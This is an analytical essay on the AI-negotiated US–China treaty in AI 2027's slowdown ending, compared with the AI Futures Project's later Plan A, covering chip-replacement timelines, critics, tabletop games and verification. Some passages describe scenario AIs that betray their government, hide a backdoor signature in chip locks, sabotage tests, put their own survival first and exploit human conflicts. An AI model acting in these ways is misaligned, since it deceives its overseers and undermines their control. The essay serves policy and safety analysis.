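The table ignores manufacturing time and assumes that treaty chips start arriving on the first day. Factories first have to make new photomasks, the stencils for a chip's pattern, and then put each wafer through hundreds of steps in sequence, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains. This takes about three months for the most advanced chips. Packaging, testing and installation take at least a few more weeks. If factories started on August 1, the first treaty chips would be in use around December.

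That contradicts the story, in which they are already a significant minority in October. It also leaves only two months of the six-month schedule for deliveries, so output would have to be 17 to 25 times today's level.

Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that superintelligences can convert factories faster than people ever have, because they can guide every worker by phone and track every supplier. This would prevent many delays in a car factory, but it would help less in a chip factory, where each wafer has to pass through hundreds of steps in order. Chip factories can rush urgent wafers by letting them skip the queues, but only a few at a time.

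### Whether the robot economy could close the gap

Some extra capacity already exists. Dean expected AI chips to use at most about 40% of TSMC's most advanced production lines by 2027. If governments took over the lines that make phone and laptop processors, they could have up to 2.5 times as many wafers for AI.

Packaging and memory have no such reserve. An AI chip needs special memory mounted beside it, and Epoch AI found that the four largest chip designers used over 90% of both the memory and the packaging in 2025. Customers have booked all of TSMC's packaging capacity through 2027, according to williamdavid's *The AI Hardware Primer*, and the company can't get a new plant ready in a quarter. Broadcom doubled the compute it shipped in Google's chips in one quarter of 2026, but the number of chips rose by only 65%, and Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*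 attributes part of the gain to more powerful chips.

Robots would therefore have to build packaging and memory plants. AI 2027 suggests that a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself in less than a year, and the special economic zones where robots build factories are running by May 2028. Suppose chipmaking capacity doubles every six months from then on, which is optimistic for such delicate factories. With Dean's output figures and a four-month delay between starting to make a chip and using it, the two countries would have replaced about a fifth of their chips by the end of January 2029. They would reach two-thirds in May and finish in July.

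The robot economy could thus cut the replacement time from a year and a half to 11 months. In the story, an 11-month replacement would leave the treaty without its supermajority for about another six months, while both countries kept building robots and weapons.

AI 2027 could keep its schedule if the two countries put the chips they already own into sealed boxes, as a less secure stopgap until new chips arrived. The stock of 128 million H100 equivalents might be about 50 million physical chips. If 100,000 robots each fitted ten boxes a day, they would finish in about seven weeks. Factories would still have to produce 50 million boxes, but the boxes would need much simpler processors than AI chips.

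They could also switch off old chips before replacements were ready. They would reach a supermajority sooner but lose AI services that their economies had come to depend on.

### How the replacement could fail

DeepCent-2, which is misaligned, helps design the chips and could hide a second signature in the lock so that the chips would later accept a model of its choosing. Safer-4 would look for this, but if Safer-4 were misaligned too, neither government could rely on the search. A laboratory might expose such a backdoor by cutting open random chips and finding circuits that weren't in the plans, or by getting a chip to run a model that nobody had approved. A well-made backdoor would do nothing until somebody used it, so months without an incident would be weak evidence of safety.

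Human engineers could not check the whole design themselves. Even an H100 from 2022 has 80 billion transistors, and the new chips would be designed by AIs far more capable than the engineers. They would have a better chance of checking the lock if it were a separate processor, simple enough for people to understand completely. A government that was losing control of the process would approve a design within days, or let production start while its engineers still couldn't explain what some part was for. The story comes close to this, since the AIs agree to design the hardware in July and the factories are converting in August.

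The swap also gives each country a new way to hide old chips, because tens of millions leave datacenters and some could disappear before they are destroyed. The two sides could require proof that one old chip had been destroyed for every treaty chip delivered. Ordinary serial numbers are easy to fake, so each chip would need a secure identity, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes as highly feasible within one to three years. Warning signs would include destruction falling behind deliveries, a country reporting unusually many lost or broken chips, and a supposedly empty site still drawing power. Hidden chips typically wear out or become obsolete within a few years, but a superhuman AI could do serious damage with them in months.

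Other countries have about a fifth of the world's AI compute, twice as much as China, and they haven't signed anything. In the story, Russia is already hinting at "strategic countermeasures." Third countries could also help a signatory cheat. Dean assumed that China was using about half of the compute outside the United States and China, much of it in Malaysia and Singapore. If that were still true in 2028, China could nearly double its compute without hiding any chips at home. The warning signs would be American or Chinese companies moving work abroad, a growing trade in used chips, and operators of foreign datacenters turning inspectors away.

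The two governments could insist that factories sell only treaty chips, whoever the buyer, but the old chips in other countries would take years to wear out. Meanwhile, once the United States and China had replaced three-quarters of their own chips, the rest of the world would have as many unlocked chips as the two combined.

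## How critics and the authors judge the ending as a whole

AI 2027 doesn't recommend its slowdown ending and admits that the ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. Critics are harsher about the ending, but most say little or nothing about its treaty. If each of the six steps had a 70% chance, the whole sequence would have about a 12% chance. Some US–China deal is more likely than that, because the two countries could reach one in other ways.

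### What the authors claim for the ending

Kokotajlo and colleagues call the slowdown ending their best guess about how people could "successfully muddle through." The ending depends on luck, rude awakenings, intense alignment work and "virtuous people winning power struggles." They endorse the vote to slow down but not many of the later choices.

For the race ending they chose what seemed most plausible, but for the slowdown ending they asked what would most likely leave humans in control. The treaty therefore belongs to a conditional forecast, which describes how things might go if they go fairly well. To find the chance that it comes true, a reader has to multiply:

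chance of this ending = chance that humans stay in control × share of those futures that resemble this one

In 2024 Kokotajlo put the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%, which leaves about 30% for all other outcomes. If, for illustration, one in ten of those outcomes resembled the slowdown ending, its chance would be 3%. Even one in three would give only 10%.

Kokotajlo and colleagues aren't sure the ending is good, either. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander summed up the outcomes in AI 2027 as "oligarchy or extinction." In the ending, the Oversight Committee, which has ten to twenty members, still controls the AI systems by 2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues find it plausible that the committee gives up this power, perhaps because members who favor democracy alert Congress or the press. They find it equally possible that the committee keeps power permanently, and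 they expect its members to have settled the matter among themselves in 2028. So the people who approve the treaty that July would probably also be fighting over who controls the AI that will carry it out.

Kokotajlo has since become more openly doubtful about the technical side. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained why he thinks a few months are too short to solve alignment, saying that "most things take more than three months." A misaligned AI could hide its failures until it was too late to correct them. Developers would probably go through several new designs on the way to superintelligence, and any of them might force a restart. Safety measures could also make each training run longer.

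In the story, OpenBrain goes from a suspect Agent-4 to an aligned Safer-2 in about three months, and to the superintelligent Safer-4 three months later. The lead author now rejects the kind of timetable that Safer-4's loyalty depends on, though he thinks a huge number of trustworthy AI researchers might solve alignment in a few years.

### The nearest thing to a probability

AI 2027 gives no probability for the slowdown ending or its treaty. The closest figure comes from the same 2026 interview, in which 80,000 Hours reports that Plan A puts the chance of its plan "or something like it" happening at 5–20%. Kokotajlo adds that even if it did happen, there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together, these figures imply a 4–17% chance of a deal that avoids catastrophe.

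That range doesn't directly apply to the July 2028 treaty. Under Plan A, two governments knowingly agree to slow down before anyone builds a superintelligence. The treaty in the story is easier for political leaders, because two AIs negotiate it and one government doesn't know the real terms, but much harder for engineers, who need to have an aligned superintelligence ready within months.

The figure may also be out of date. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo had changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan by early August. He told the programme that the July letter from AI company employees was "really encouraging," which suggests he had raised his estimate.

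### What happens in the tabletop games

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played the AI in one of the AI 2027 team's tabletop exercises, which he describes in *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*. About a dozen people took part, including one playing the US President and one representing everyone working on AI safety. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and AI improved as fast as it does in AI 2027.

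Dice rolls determined the AI's goals in the games. Adler rolled an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity. The share of games that end well therefore depends partly on the odds the designers set for each roll. The games are more useful as evidence of what informed people do when they have to decide quickly.

Kokotajlo has said that a "Grand Treaty" comes up quite often in the games, but his team has not published a count. Max Harms of MIRI asked for one in April 2025. A count would help but still leave a lot of uncertainty. If 10 of the roughly 25 games played before publication had ended in a treaty, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of a treaty would run from about 21% to 61%, even if every game were a fair model of the world.

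One player has described two later games. In the first, the American government was more competent and more worried about AI than the organizers expect a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were too afraid of opposing the United States to support it. In the second game, the Chinese government was the competent and worried one, and the AIs won easily. China had nothing to offer the United States, which was ahead and didn't care about the danger.

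The second game closely resembles the December 2027 talks, in which China wants a slowdown and the United States can wait. It suggests that a treaty depends more on what the American President believes than on how badly China wants one. But two games are weak evidence, and Kokotajlo thinks the Chinese side could have pushed harder for a deal early on.

The second game is also relevant to the June summit. In it, the AI companies tested mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, so they missed that the AI was seeking power. Everyone important had an AI adviser by then, and the AIs exploited conflicts between people to achieve their own goals.

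Intelligence Rising, a separate game, has a longer record. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) drew on facilitators' observations from 43 games over four years, with almost 200 hours of play. Players usually ended up in a race between countries or companies and found cooperation very difficult, though good outcomes almost always required it. These observations don't show how often real governments would cooperate, but they make it harder to treat Kokotajlo's "quite often" as typical.

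### Harms and the "wildly optimistic miracles"

Harms, writing for himself and not for MIRI as a whole, says the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" and that the race ending is the only realistic path in AI 2027. He calls the slowdown ending an exercise in hope. He doesn't mean this as an insult, since he has written such an exercise himself, but he wants readers to know that this is what they are reading.

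Harms mainly objects that the ending overrates people's ability to coordinate. Besides expecting both countries to cheat, he doubts that American politics would stay calm enough for the treaty to last. In the story, the Oversight Committee includes several of the President's allies, yet it gives both political parties similar access to superhuman AI before the 2028 election. Harms thinks this "smells like hopium." He expects that Donald Trump would try to run for a third term, which the Constitution forbids, and that the resulting split would wreck the cooperation. If the cooperation survived, he expects Trump to have the AIs do whatever was needed to get him re-elected.

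The third term is a guess about one man, but the election could threaten the treaty without it. The governments sign the treaty four months before the election and are still replacing the chips well after it. The opposition candidate wants Congress to control the AI and could easily attack an agreement that a secretive committee had approved, but in the story this never threatens the treaty.

Harms also asks what would hold society together during such rapid change. He says that fear of oligarchy and the claim that owning an AI is slavery could break it apart. People have to do more to keep the peace in the slowdown ending than in the race ending, where a superintelligence with its own plans keeps the peace for as long as that is useful to it.

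He says much less about the treaty's terms, and he finds an AI-assisted treaty plausible in the race ending. So he mostly doubts that people could keep control and honor an agreement, and hardly doubts that they would sign one.

### The missing third ending

*LessDoom*, a response published the day after AI 2027, objects to the choice of endings. It argues that if one ending leads to abundance and the other to everyone's death, most readers will ignore the disclaimers and take the first as policy advice. It also says AI 2027 leaves out the main drawback of slowing down, because neither ending shows Chinese companies winning.

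*LessDoom* doesn't discuss the treaty, but we can test it by imagining a third ending in which OpenBrain never recovers its lead. In July 2028 the misaligned DeepCent-2 would then have been the stronger side, with less reason to offer anything. Safer-4 could still have bargained if it could do serious damage, but would probably have received a smaller share of space and less say over what happened on Earth. The treaty's good outcome may therefore depend on the US having the stronger AI as well as on alignment.

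A reader who replied to the post argued that slowing down gives a rival room to slow down too, and that China may not want to race. This argument doesn't fit the story, in which DeepCent is behind and keeps going when OpenBrain stops. The reader also argued, more convincingly, that an unaligned AI would kill everyone whichever country built it, so who wins matters only if the winner's AI is aligned.

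The response also criticizes AI 2027 for assuming that all the advanced AIs in a project are alike and share one goal. It argues for many different AIs that watch each other and report to humans. The July bargain shows a limit to this idea. Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 come from different countries and want different things, yet they make a deal because they see more to gain from it than from exposing each other. Safer-4 does report DeepCent-2's confession to the White House, but Beijing never learns of it.

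### Buterin on defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks AI 2027 gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he points out that the scenario has cures for cancer and aging by 2029, and argues that people with that technology should be much harder to kill with a virus than people are today.

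Buterin roughly estimates that better air filtering and ventilation might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant testing by a factor of 3 and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut it by a factor of 18, enough to stop even measles, which spreads from one person to about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. He also expects AI to find and fix software bugs faster than attackers can use them, and he wants people to have their own AIs that warn them about manipulation.

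Most of this concerns the biological attack in the race ending. But if he is right about defence, an honest treaty would also be easier to reach, because falling behind would be less dangerous. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the American chance of winning a war rose from 50% to 90% in six months, which gave China a reason to attack early. If better defences kept that chance from rising above 70%, the gain would be 20 points, less than the war's combined cost of 30, and China would no longer have that reason. The United States would also gain less by waiting, since it could expect 55 points from a war in June instead of 75.

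Buterin's advice about personal AIs applies to China's leaders, who badly need an adviser other than DeepCent-2. They have older models test it in June 2028, but DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged those tests.

He says little about the slowdown ending itself, but he writes that even if the United States slows down and succeeds, it isn't clear how humanity stops depending on the continued alignment of a single superintelligent mind. The treaty makes this dependence harder to escape, because no later order can override Consensus-1.

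Buterin thinks a treaty regulating the most advanced hardware is probably the least intrusive and most robust way to slow down risky AI. He worries most that armed forces and their contractors would push for an exemption. The story neither describes nor rules out such an exemption.

### How little of the criticism reaches the treaty

Buterin observed in July 2025 that most critical responses were about how soon superhuman AI would arrive. Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027*, for example, argues that the superhuman coder comes too early. A critic who rejects the events of March 2027 has little reason to assess the July 2028 treaty. Gatlen makes the most detailed objections to a bargain between AIs, but they are about the race ending.

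The lack of objections to the treaty therefore isn't a sign that experts accept it. *AI 2027* also gives critics little to assess, since it describes how the treaty is enforced but hardly any of its terms. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, which criticizes Plan A, lists questions that any US–China deal would have to settle, including who keeps the technological lead, who inspects sites linked to the military and who gets the gains after a slowdown. The July 2028 treaty supposedly satisfies both governments on such matters, but the story doesn't explain how.

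### Early coverage in Chinese

Most of the early Chinese-language coverage of AI 2027 did not mention the treaty, although China's view of it matters as much as America's. Researchers searched Chinese news sites, video platforms, forums and blogs, and used an AI research tool to find more. They focused on April 4–7, 2025, and analyzed nine items: an article that ran on two mainstream news sites, a forum thread, two videos and five posts by bloggers.

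Four of the nine leave out the rivalry between the United States and China. The news article gives a timeline without any of the events involving China, and one of the videos is a podcast excerpt that ends before the discussion of the race. A fifth item mentions the rivalry only briefly. The other four discuss it more openly:

- The forum thread, with about 155,000 views, includes many complaints that AI 2027 is biased against China.
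- A video summary covers the slowdown ending but skips the protests that bring down the Communist government.
- One blogger describes a Chinese AI betraying its makers in secret talks with an American one. He leaves out the slowdown ending, so his readers don't learn about the treaty of July 2028.
- Another blogger does tell readers about a deal with a weaker Chinese superintelligence, in a post that calls AI 2027 "a science fiction article." It had 24 views two weeks later.

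The researchers suspect writers censored themselves, but couldn't rule out instructions from editors or officials. The AI 2027 website remained accessible in China. Nine items from four days, most with tiny audiences, can't show what the Chinese public thinks, let alone the government.

Chinese officials can still read the full story, in which both governments welcome the treaty and the Communist Party is then brought down by its own AI. Anyone who remembered this would have good reason to distrust a treaty drafted by two AIs. By publishing the story, Kokotajlo and colleagues may have made its July 2028 step slightly less likely.

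### An illustration: six steps at 70%

For the story to come true as written, all six steps have to happen. The chance of that is the chance of the first step, times the chance of the second if the first has happened, and so on:

chance of the whole story = P(1) × P(2 if 1) × P(3 if 1 and 2) × … × P(6 if 1 to 5)

Nobody has measured these chances, so the numbers here are illustrative. If each of the six steps has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance that all six happen is 0.7⁶, or about 12%.

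| Chance of each step | Chance of all six |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 4.7% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |

The story therefore probably won't happen, even if every step is fairly believable. One unlikely step can lower the overall probability as much as six moderately likely ones. If five steps had a 90% chance each and the last had only 20%, the overall probability would again be about 12%.

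A detailed story tends to feel more likely than it is because each event seems to explain the next. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes an experiment at a conference of forecasters. One group estimated how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the likelihood of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher estimate, although a break with an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason. In the same way, a treaty that follows a leak, a vote and a failed summit can seem more likely than a treaty alone.

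Harms raises a related problem, the planning fallacy. People who imagine a project one plausible step at a time usually leave out the surprises that delay it, such as a war or a terrorist attack. Any particular surprise is unlikely, so a forecaster who always chooses the most likely next event will never include one, even though some surprise is very likely over three years.

Detail also gives readers something to check. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that many ambitious plans for AI prove unworkable once somebody thinks through what would happen if people carried them out. For example, the claim that both sides replace their chips within several months looks less plausible once someone counts the chips.

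### Why the steps are not independent

The 12% assumes that each step still has a 70% chance after the earlier ones have happened. In reality, the same things affect several steps. Suppose there is a 50% chance that leaders take misalignment seriously. If they do, each step has a 90% chance, and if they don't, each has a 50% chance. Any single step still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance of all six is

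0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.27

or 27%, more than twice as high. Each success is evidence that the leaders are worried. After the first step, the chance of the second rises from 70% to 76%, and after five successes the chance of the sixth is 88%. So a committee vote like the one in October 2027 should make people think the later steps more likely as well.

Success at one step can also make a later one harder. The better the United States protects its lead after the vote, the less its President needs a deal. If the two countries develop reliable inspections early, the December talks might succeed and produce a treaty sooner than in the story.

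### Other ways to reach a deal

The chance of any US–China deal has to include all the futures in which the story fails but the two countries agree on something anyway:

chance of some deal = chance of the story + chance that it fails × chance of a deal in that case

If the story has a 12% chance and one in ten of the other futures also contains a deal, the total chance of a deal is about 21% (0.12 + 0.88 × 0.1). If one in four does, the total is 34%.

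The two governments could, for example, reach the deal that the scenario's diplomats fail to reach in December 2027. They could also lead a coalition that restricts training and dangerous research before anyone builds a superintelligence, as Scher and colleagues propose. Kokotajlo now thinks a deal is more likely if the United States regulates its own companies first. None of these routes depends on a leaked memo, a 6–4 vote or a Chinese AI that betrays its government.

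The total would also include agreements like the one in the race ending, which both countries sign before almost everyone dies. A forecaster who asks only whether the United States and China will sign an AI treaty by 2030 would count that agreement as a success.

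## What the authors changed in the deal they recommended in 2026

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, the United States and China agree to slow AI down in 2029, about a year before anyone would otherwise build a superintelligence. Human officials negotiate the deal, both governments know its terms, and either can leave, none of which is true of the July 2028 treaty in AI 2027.

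Plan A therefore doesn't require an aligned superintelligence within months, but it does require an American president to give up part of the US lead voluntarily, which the President in AI 2027 refuses to do.

### A recommendation, with a forecast inside it

The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists six authors. Four of them, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Dean, also wrote AI 2027, and Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt are new. Scott Alexander wrote some of the text but chose not to be a co-author.

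AI 2027 was a forecast, whereas Plan A assumes that the US government follows the authors' advice, as Kokotajlo explained in Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040 Plan A*. He told 80,000 Hours that everything apart from the main recommendations is still a prediction of what would happen if someone carried them out. China, for example, tries to cheat, as the authors think it really would.

The authors never endorsed the July 2028 treaty, so a difference between the two deals doesn't necessarily mean they changed their minds. But it does show what they leave out when they choose the terms themselves.

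In Plan A's story, AI becomes the biggest issue in the 2028 presidential election, and the candidates debate five options:

- *Plan D* (default): race as fast as possible.
- *Plan C*: slow down by a few months at most, so that the United States stays ahead of China.
- *Plan B*: do the same, but also hold China back with strict export controls, cyberattacks or even military strikes.
- *Plan A*: make a deal with China that each side can check, and develop AI slowly and in public.
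- *Plan S*: shut it all down.

In the slowdown ending, the American government follows something close to Plan B until July 2028. The authors also wrote short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, in which talks with China fail because the United States won't let China check whether Americans are complying.

### The two deals side by side

| | AI 2027's slowdown ending | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of scenario | Forecast of how things might go if they go fairly well | Recommendation |
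| When the deal comes | July 2028, about three months after OpenBrain completes a superintelligence | 2029, about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive and 11 years before it does |
| Who negotiates | Two superintelligences, whose public terms both governments accept | American and Chinese officials, who consult other countries from the start |
| What brings them to talk | DeepCent-2's secret offer to betray China | Fear of losing control of AI, of war and of extreme concentrations of power; China also fears losing the race |
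| What it limits | Which AI systems a chip can run | AI research that AI systems carry out at runaway speed, and the abilities of new models, under a ceiling that both countries raise together |
| How the two sides track chips | They replace their chips with treaty-compliant ones in matched batches | They locate about 98.5% of existing chips and move them to datacenters that both can inspect |
| Time to build the verification | Factories start converting after a month, and the replacement takes several more | One to two years, or 6 to 18 months in a crash programme |
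| What China receives | Publicly, peace and almost everything it wants; secretly, the overthrow of its government | American research methods, time to catch up and inspectors in American datacenters |
| How it ends | No later order can override Consensus-1, and the Chinese government falls in 2030 | If the deal breaks down, each side can destroy the other's new datacenters; if it holds, superintelligence arrives in 2040 |

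Plan A also spreads power more widely than the slowdown ending, which concentrates half of the world's AI compute in one American project. Plan A lets companies in several countries catch up with the leaders, because Kokotajlo thinks that even ten leading companies are "a monopoly waiting to happen" if one government can take them all over.

### How Plan A would work

Alexander describes in Astral Codex Ten how the deal would control chips. The two governments would order the few companies that design or make AI chips, such as Nvidia, Huawei and TSMC, to supply only licensed customers. The governments would then locate existing chips, partly through manufacturers' sales records, and move them to licensed sites where the other country's auditors could monitor them.

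The authors expect the governments to find 98.5% of existing chips. Kokotajlo's 99% figure is instead the share of useful AI compute that sits in large datacenters.

Some of these datacenters would only serve customers, whose conversations would stay private. Engineers would limit the connections between the chips there, which would make training a large model extremely inefficient. Research and training would take place in other datacenters, whose activity would appear on a public website in real time. Kokotajlo calls this *total research transparency*. It covers the methods for building a model but not its weights, so terrorists couldn't download a model and remove its safety training.

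He told 80,000 Hours that monthly inspections would give a company a month between visits to break the rules, and that a few officials could mistake dangerous training for harmless safety research. If the records were public, rival companies would have the expertise and the motive to object. Some of his co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. He admits that total transparency is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen.

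In the scenario, AI development stops for about six months in 2029 while the two countries install the monitoring equipment. They then train better models at a controlled pace until the mid-2030s, when they pause with models about as capable as the best human experts. Billions of copies of these models work on alignment, and the pause continues until the problem is solved.

The "one to two years" for verification technology is Alexander's figure. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the most detailed political criticism of the plan, Dave Friedman doubts this schedule. He points out that, by the authors' own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track.

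Kokotajlo says the plan does not have to wait for new technology. The United States and China could switch off their chips today, and inspectors could confirm that they were "cold and off" until the new equipment was ready, which he thinks would take 6 to 18 months. He estimates that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that each new datacenter would then cost 0.1–1% more.

This fallback matters more now than it did in July. Plan A's story leaves more than two years to prepare, but by November the authors expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless someone slowed development. If governments began a two-year programme in December 2026, they would finish in December 2028, a year after the end of the forecast period. They might therefore have to switch the chips off first, and either leader would find the economic cost of that much harder to accept than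 a monitoring device.

### The case that cheating would not pay

The authors tested the plan against a secret Chinese project beneath a hydroelectric power station, with smuggled chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s by the start of 2029, half of them used for AI research. To win, the project must stay hidden and progress fast enough, and the authors put the chance of both at less than 10%.

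AI 2027 assumed that a project with 5% of the compute would do research at about 5% of the speed. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a different rough estimate, that ten times the compute makes research about three times as fast and a tenth of the compute makes it three times slower. As a formula,

relative speed = (share of compute)^0.48

The exponent is log₁₀ 3, or about 0.48. By this estimate, small projects are much faster than AI 2027 assumed.

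| Hidden project's compute, as a share of its rivals' | Speed if proportional, as in AI 2027 | Speed on Kokotajlo's 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 24% |
| 1.5% | 1.5% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 8% |

The secret project has 0.5% of the compute that everyone else uses for research. At 8% of the speed, it would need about 12 years to do a year's work. This fits Alexander's report that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

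But several competing companies share the rest of that compute. If the leading company had 20 million H100 equivalents, the secret project would have a fortieth as much and would need about six years to do what that company could do in one. It might take longer because it couldn't easily get more chips, or less time because its staff could read everyone else's published methods. The authors try to limit how much published methods would help by slowing the invention of new algorithms and relying more on additional compute.

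Kokotajlo argues that if a small cluster could go much faster and reach superintelligence in two years, the big datacenters could do it in a few months, so the present race would be even more dangerous than he believes. That is a good argument for preferring a deal to a race, but it doesn't show that a deal would be safe from a secret project.

Nor does a 10% chance of winning make cheating a bad bet by itself. Suppose, as in the earlier example with invented numbers, that an honest country gets 50 points from a deal and a successful cheat gets 100. With a 10% chance of success, cheating pays if

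0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (points left after failure) > 50

or whenever a failed attempt leaves the country with more than about 44 points. If the only punishment were an angry meeting and some tariffs, cheating could still be worthwhile.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog made the related objection that slowing America could be a goal in itself, so China would gain by joining Plan A and running a secret project even if the project never won. The reader put the chance of this well above 10%. But the authors' 10% is the chance that such a project succeeds, and they could accept that China might well try.

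China would also get the American slowdown if it signed the deal and complied. A secret project would put that benefit at risk, because the United States could speed up again if it discovered the project. The objection is strongest if Chinese leaders expect Washington to overlook a violation rather than end a deal that the American economy has come to depend on.

*What Plan A Cannot Verify* accepts that the design makes cheating visible and damaging to the cheater, but points out that even with better equipment, someone would still have to decide whether missing compute is an accounting error or the first sign of a secret project.

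### What happens if the deal breaks down

Plan A lets both countries keep building datacenters, so a race that restarted in the 2030s could be much faster than the one they had stopped. Kokotajlo estimates that a hundred times the compute would make research about ten times as fast, so a final stretch that would have taken a year in 2029 would take about five weeks.

The authors therefore want each side to be able to destroy the other's new datacenters. New chips in the United States would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. If leaders distrusted such a device, American companies could instead build in Mongolia and Chinese companies in Canada, where the rival country could easily seize the sites. The owners would presumably wreck their own chips before a seizure. Kokotajlo hopes this would be less likely to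 start a world war than missiles aimed at datacenters outside Washington.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, doubts the threat would be credible. If the United States destroyed China's compute, it would lose its own in return, and by then much of its economy would run on AI. China might bet that no president would do it. Kokotajlo accepts that the damage would be huge and wants it to be, because governments would use a less damaging threat in every trade dispute. He also concedes that the system could fail when a danger was serious but uncertain. For instance, an American company might claim to have solved alignment, and other governments might be too unsure of the risk to ruin their economies over it.

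Friedman fears the opposite failure, that a country expecting to lose its datacenters in a crisis might seize or sabotage its rival's first, perhaps after a false alarm. Nuclear forces are less exposed to this risk because enough of them can survive an attack to strike back.

Davidson would rather restrict new datacenters and let algorithms improve. If that deal collapsed, companies would need years to build the missing compute. Kokotajlo called this "a very reasonable alternative," but he prefers his own version because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are more likely than larger versions of familiar kinds to break existing safety methods.

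His point about algorithms also applies to Plan A. Destroying the new datacenters would return both countries to roughly their old levels of compute, but China would keep the American methods it had read. The United States would leave the deal having lost much of the lead it had when it joined.

The authors expect the deal to be fragile. According to Friedman, they put the chance that it collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%, which is about 6.3% a year if the risk is the same every year (0.937¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). Among Alexander's precedents, the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran "barely made it two years."

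### Why the two governments might agree

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Americans have three separate reasons to want the deal, any one of which might be enough. They could lose control of AI, a president or chief executive could use superintelligence to become a dictator, or rival countries could start a war because they feared what the United States was about to build. A national security official who dismissed the first danger could still worry about a dictatorship.

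He thinks China's leaders currently have less reason to agree, because they probably don't take loss of control seriously and think waiting helps them. They might change their minds after more incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face. Or they might realize that the American advantage in compute will keep them behind until someone builds superintelligence. In that case they would want a deal even if they never worried about misalignment.

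When asked which country was less likely to want a deal, he said probably the United States. It is more likely to take the danger seriously, but because it is ahead, it may decide that everything is fine. This is the same obstacle as in AI 2027.

Friedman argues that Plan A can't avoid a trade-off between winning over Beijing and winning over Washington. China would receive American algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier. He thinks these terms are the most likely to persuade Beijing, but also the most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. If the United States kept a decisive lead instead, China would see the agreement as a way to contain it and subject it to inspections.

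Kokotajlo answers that the United States would give up its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in compute, and that diplomats could adjust the terms if either side found them too generous. He also says that poor security already lets China obtain most American methods, so publishing them gives away less than it seems. But that also makes publication a weaker incentive for China to sign. China's main gain would then be the slowdown itself, which Alexander describes as an enforced tie for the country that is losing.

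To illustrate what the disagreement depends on with invented numbers, suppose a deal leaves 100 points of influence to divide. Without a deal, the United States expects 80 points and China expects 30, a total of 110, because each is somewhat too confident. A side that believes a race has a 30% chance of ending in disaster for everybody cuts its expectation by 30%.

| Who believes in the 30% risk | Least the United States would accept | Least China would accept | Total | Is a deal possible? |
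|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80 | 30 | 110 | No |
| China only | 80 | 21 | 101 | No |
| United States only | 56 | 30 | 86 | Yes |
| Both | 56 | 21 | 77 | Yes |

Friedman is right that inspections can't create terms both sides would accept. Fear of the race could help create them, and in this example American fear does far more than Chinese fear because the United States expects more from winning. But the deal still has to give China 21 to 30 points, and Friedman doubts that its leaders would share Plan A's values. They might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under the Party's control to stronger AI that foreigners could inspect.

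His second objection is that each government lacks abilities the plan requires. China can direct companies and build quickly, but it is poor at independent auditing and openness. The United States has stronger courts and more private expertise, but its president can't reorganize an industry without Congress and the courts. Plan A needs each country to acquire the other's strengths within about three years. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement raised the possibility that a government frightened enough to make this deal would nationalize its AI companies instead.

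### What Kokotajlo would change

Plan A has almost no serious American regulation before the deal. Kokotajlo regrets this and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first. China would take an American proposal more seriously if the United States had already made some sacrifices, and the rules would give some protection if AI advanced faster than the negotiations. The critic Richard Ngo also persuaded him that the scenario gives too much weight to the idea of a race, since many Americans want regulation whatever China does.

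One rule he suggests would limit the leading companies to using 20% of their compute for research and training, down from perhaps half today. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25–50%. His estimate of how compute affects progress implies a similar slowdown, because 40% of the current research compute would produce about 65% of the current speed.

If Chinese companies continued at the old pace, they would close a six-month gap in about 17 months. Kokotajlo expects them to catch up much less, because Chinese developers copy so many American methods that slowing the United States would slow them too. In the AI 2027 slowdown, the American pause doesn't slow China this way, because by then DeepCent has a superhuman researcher of its own and keeps going.

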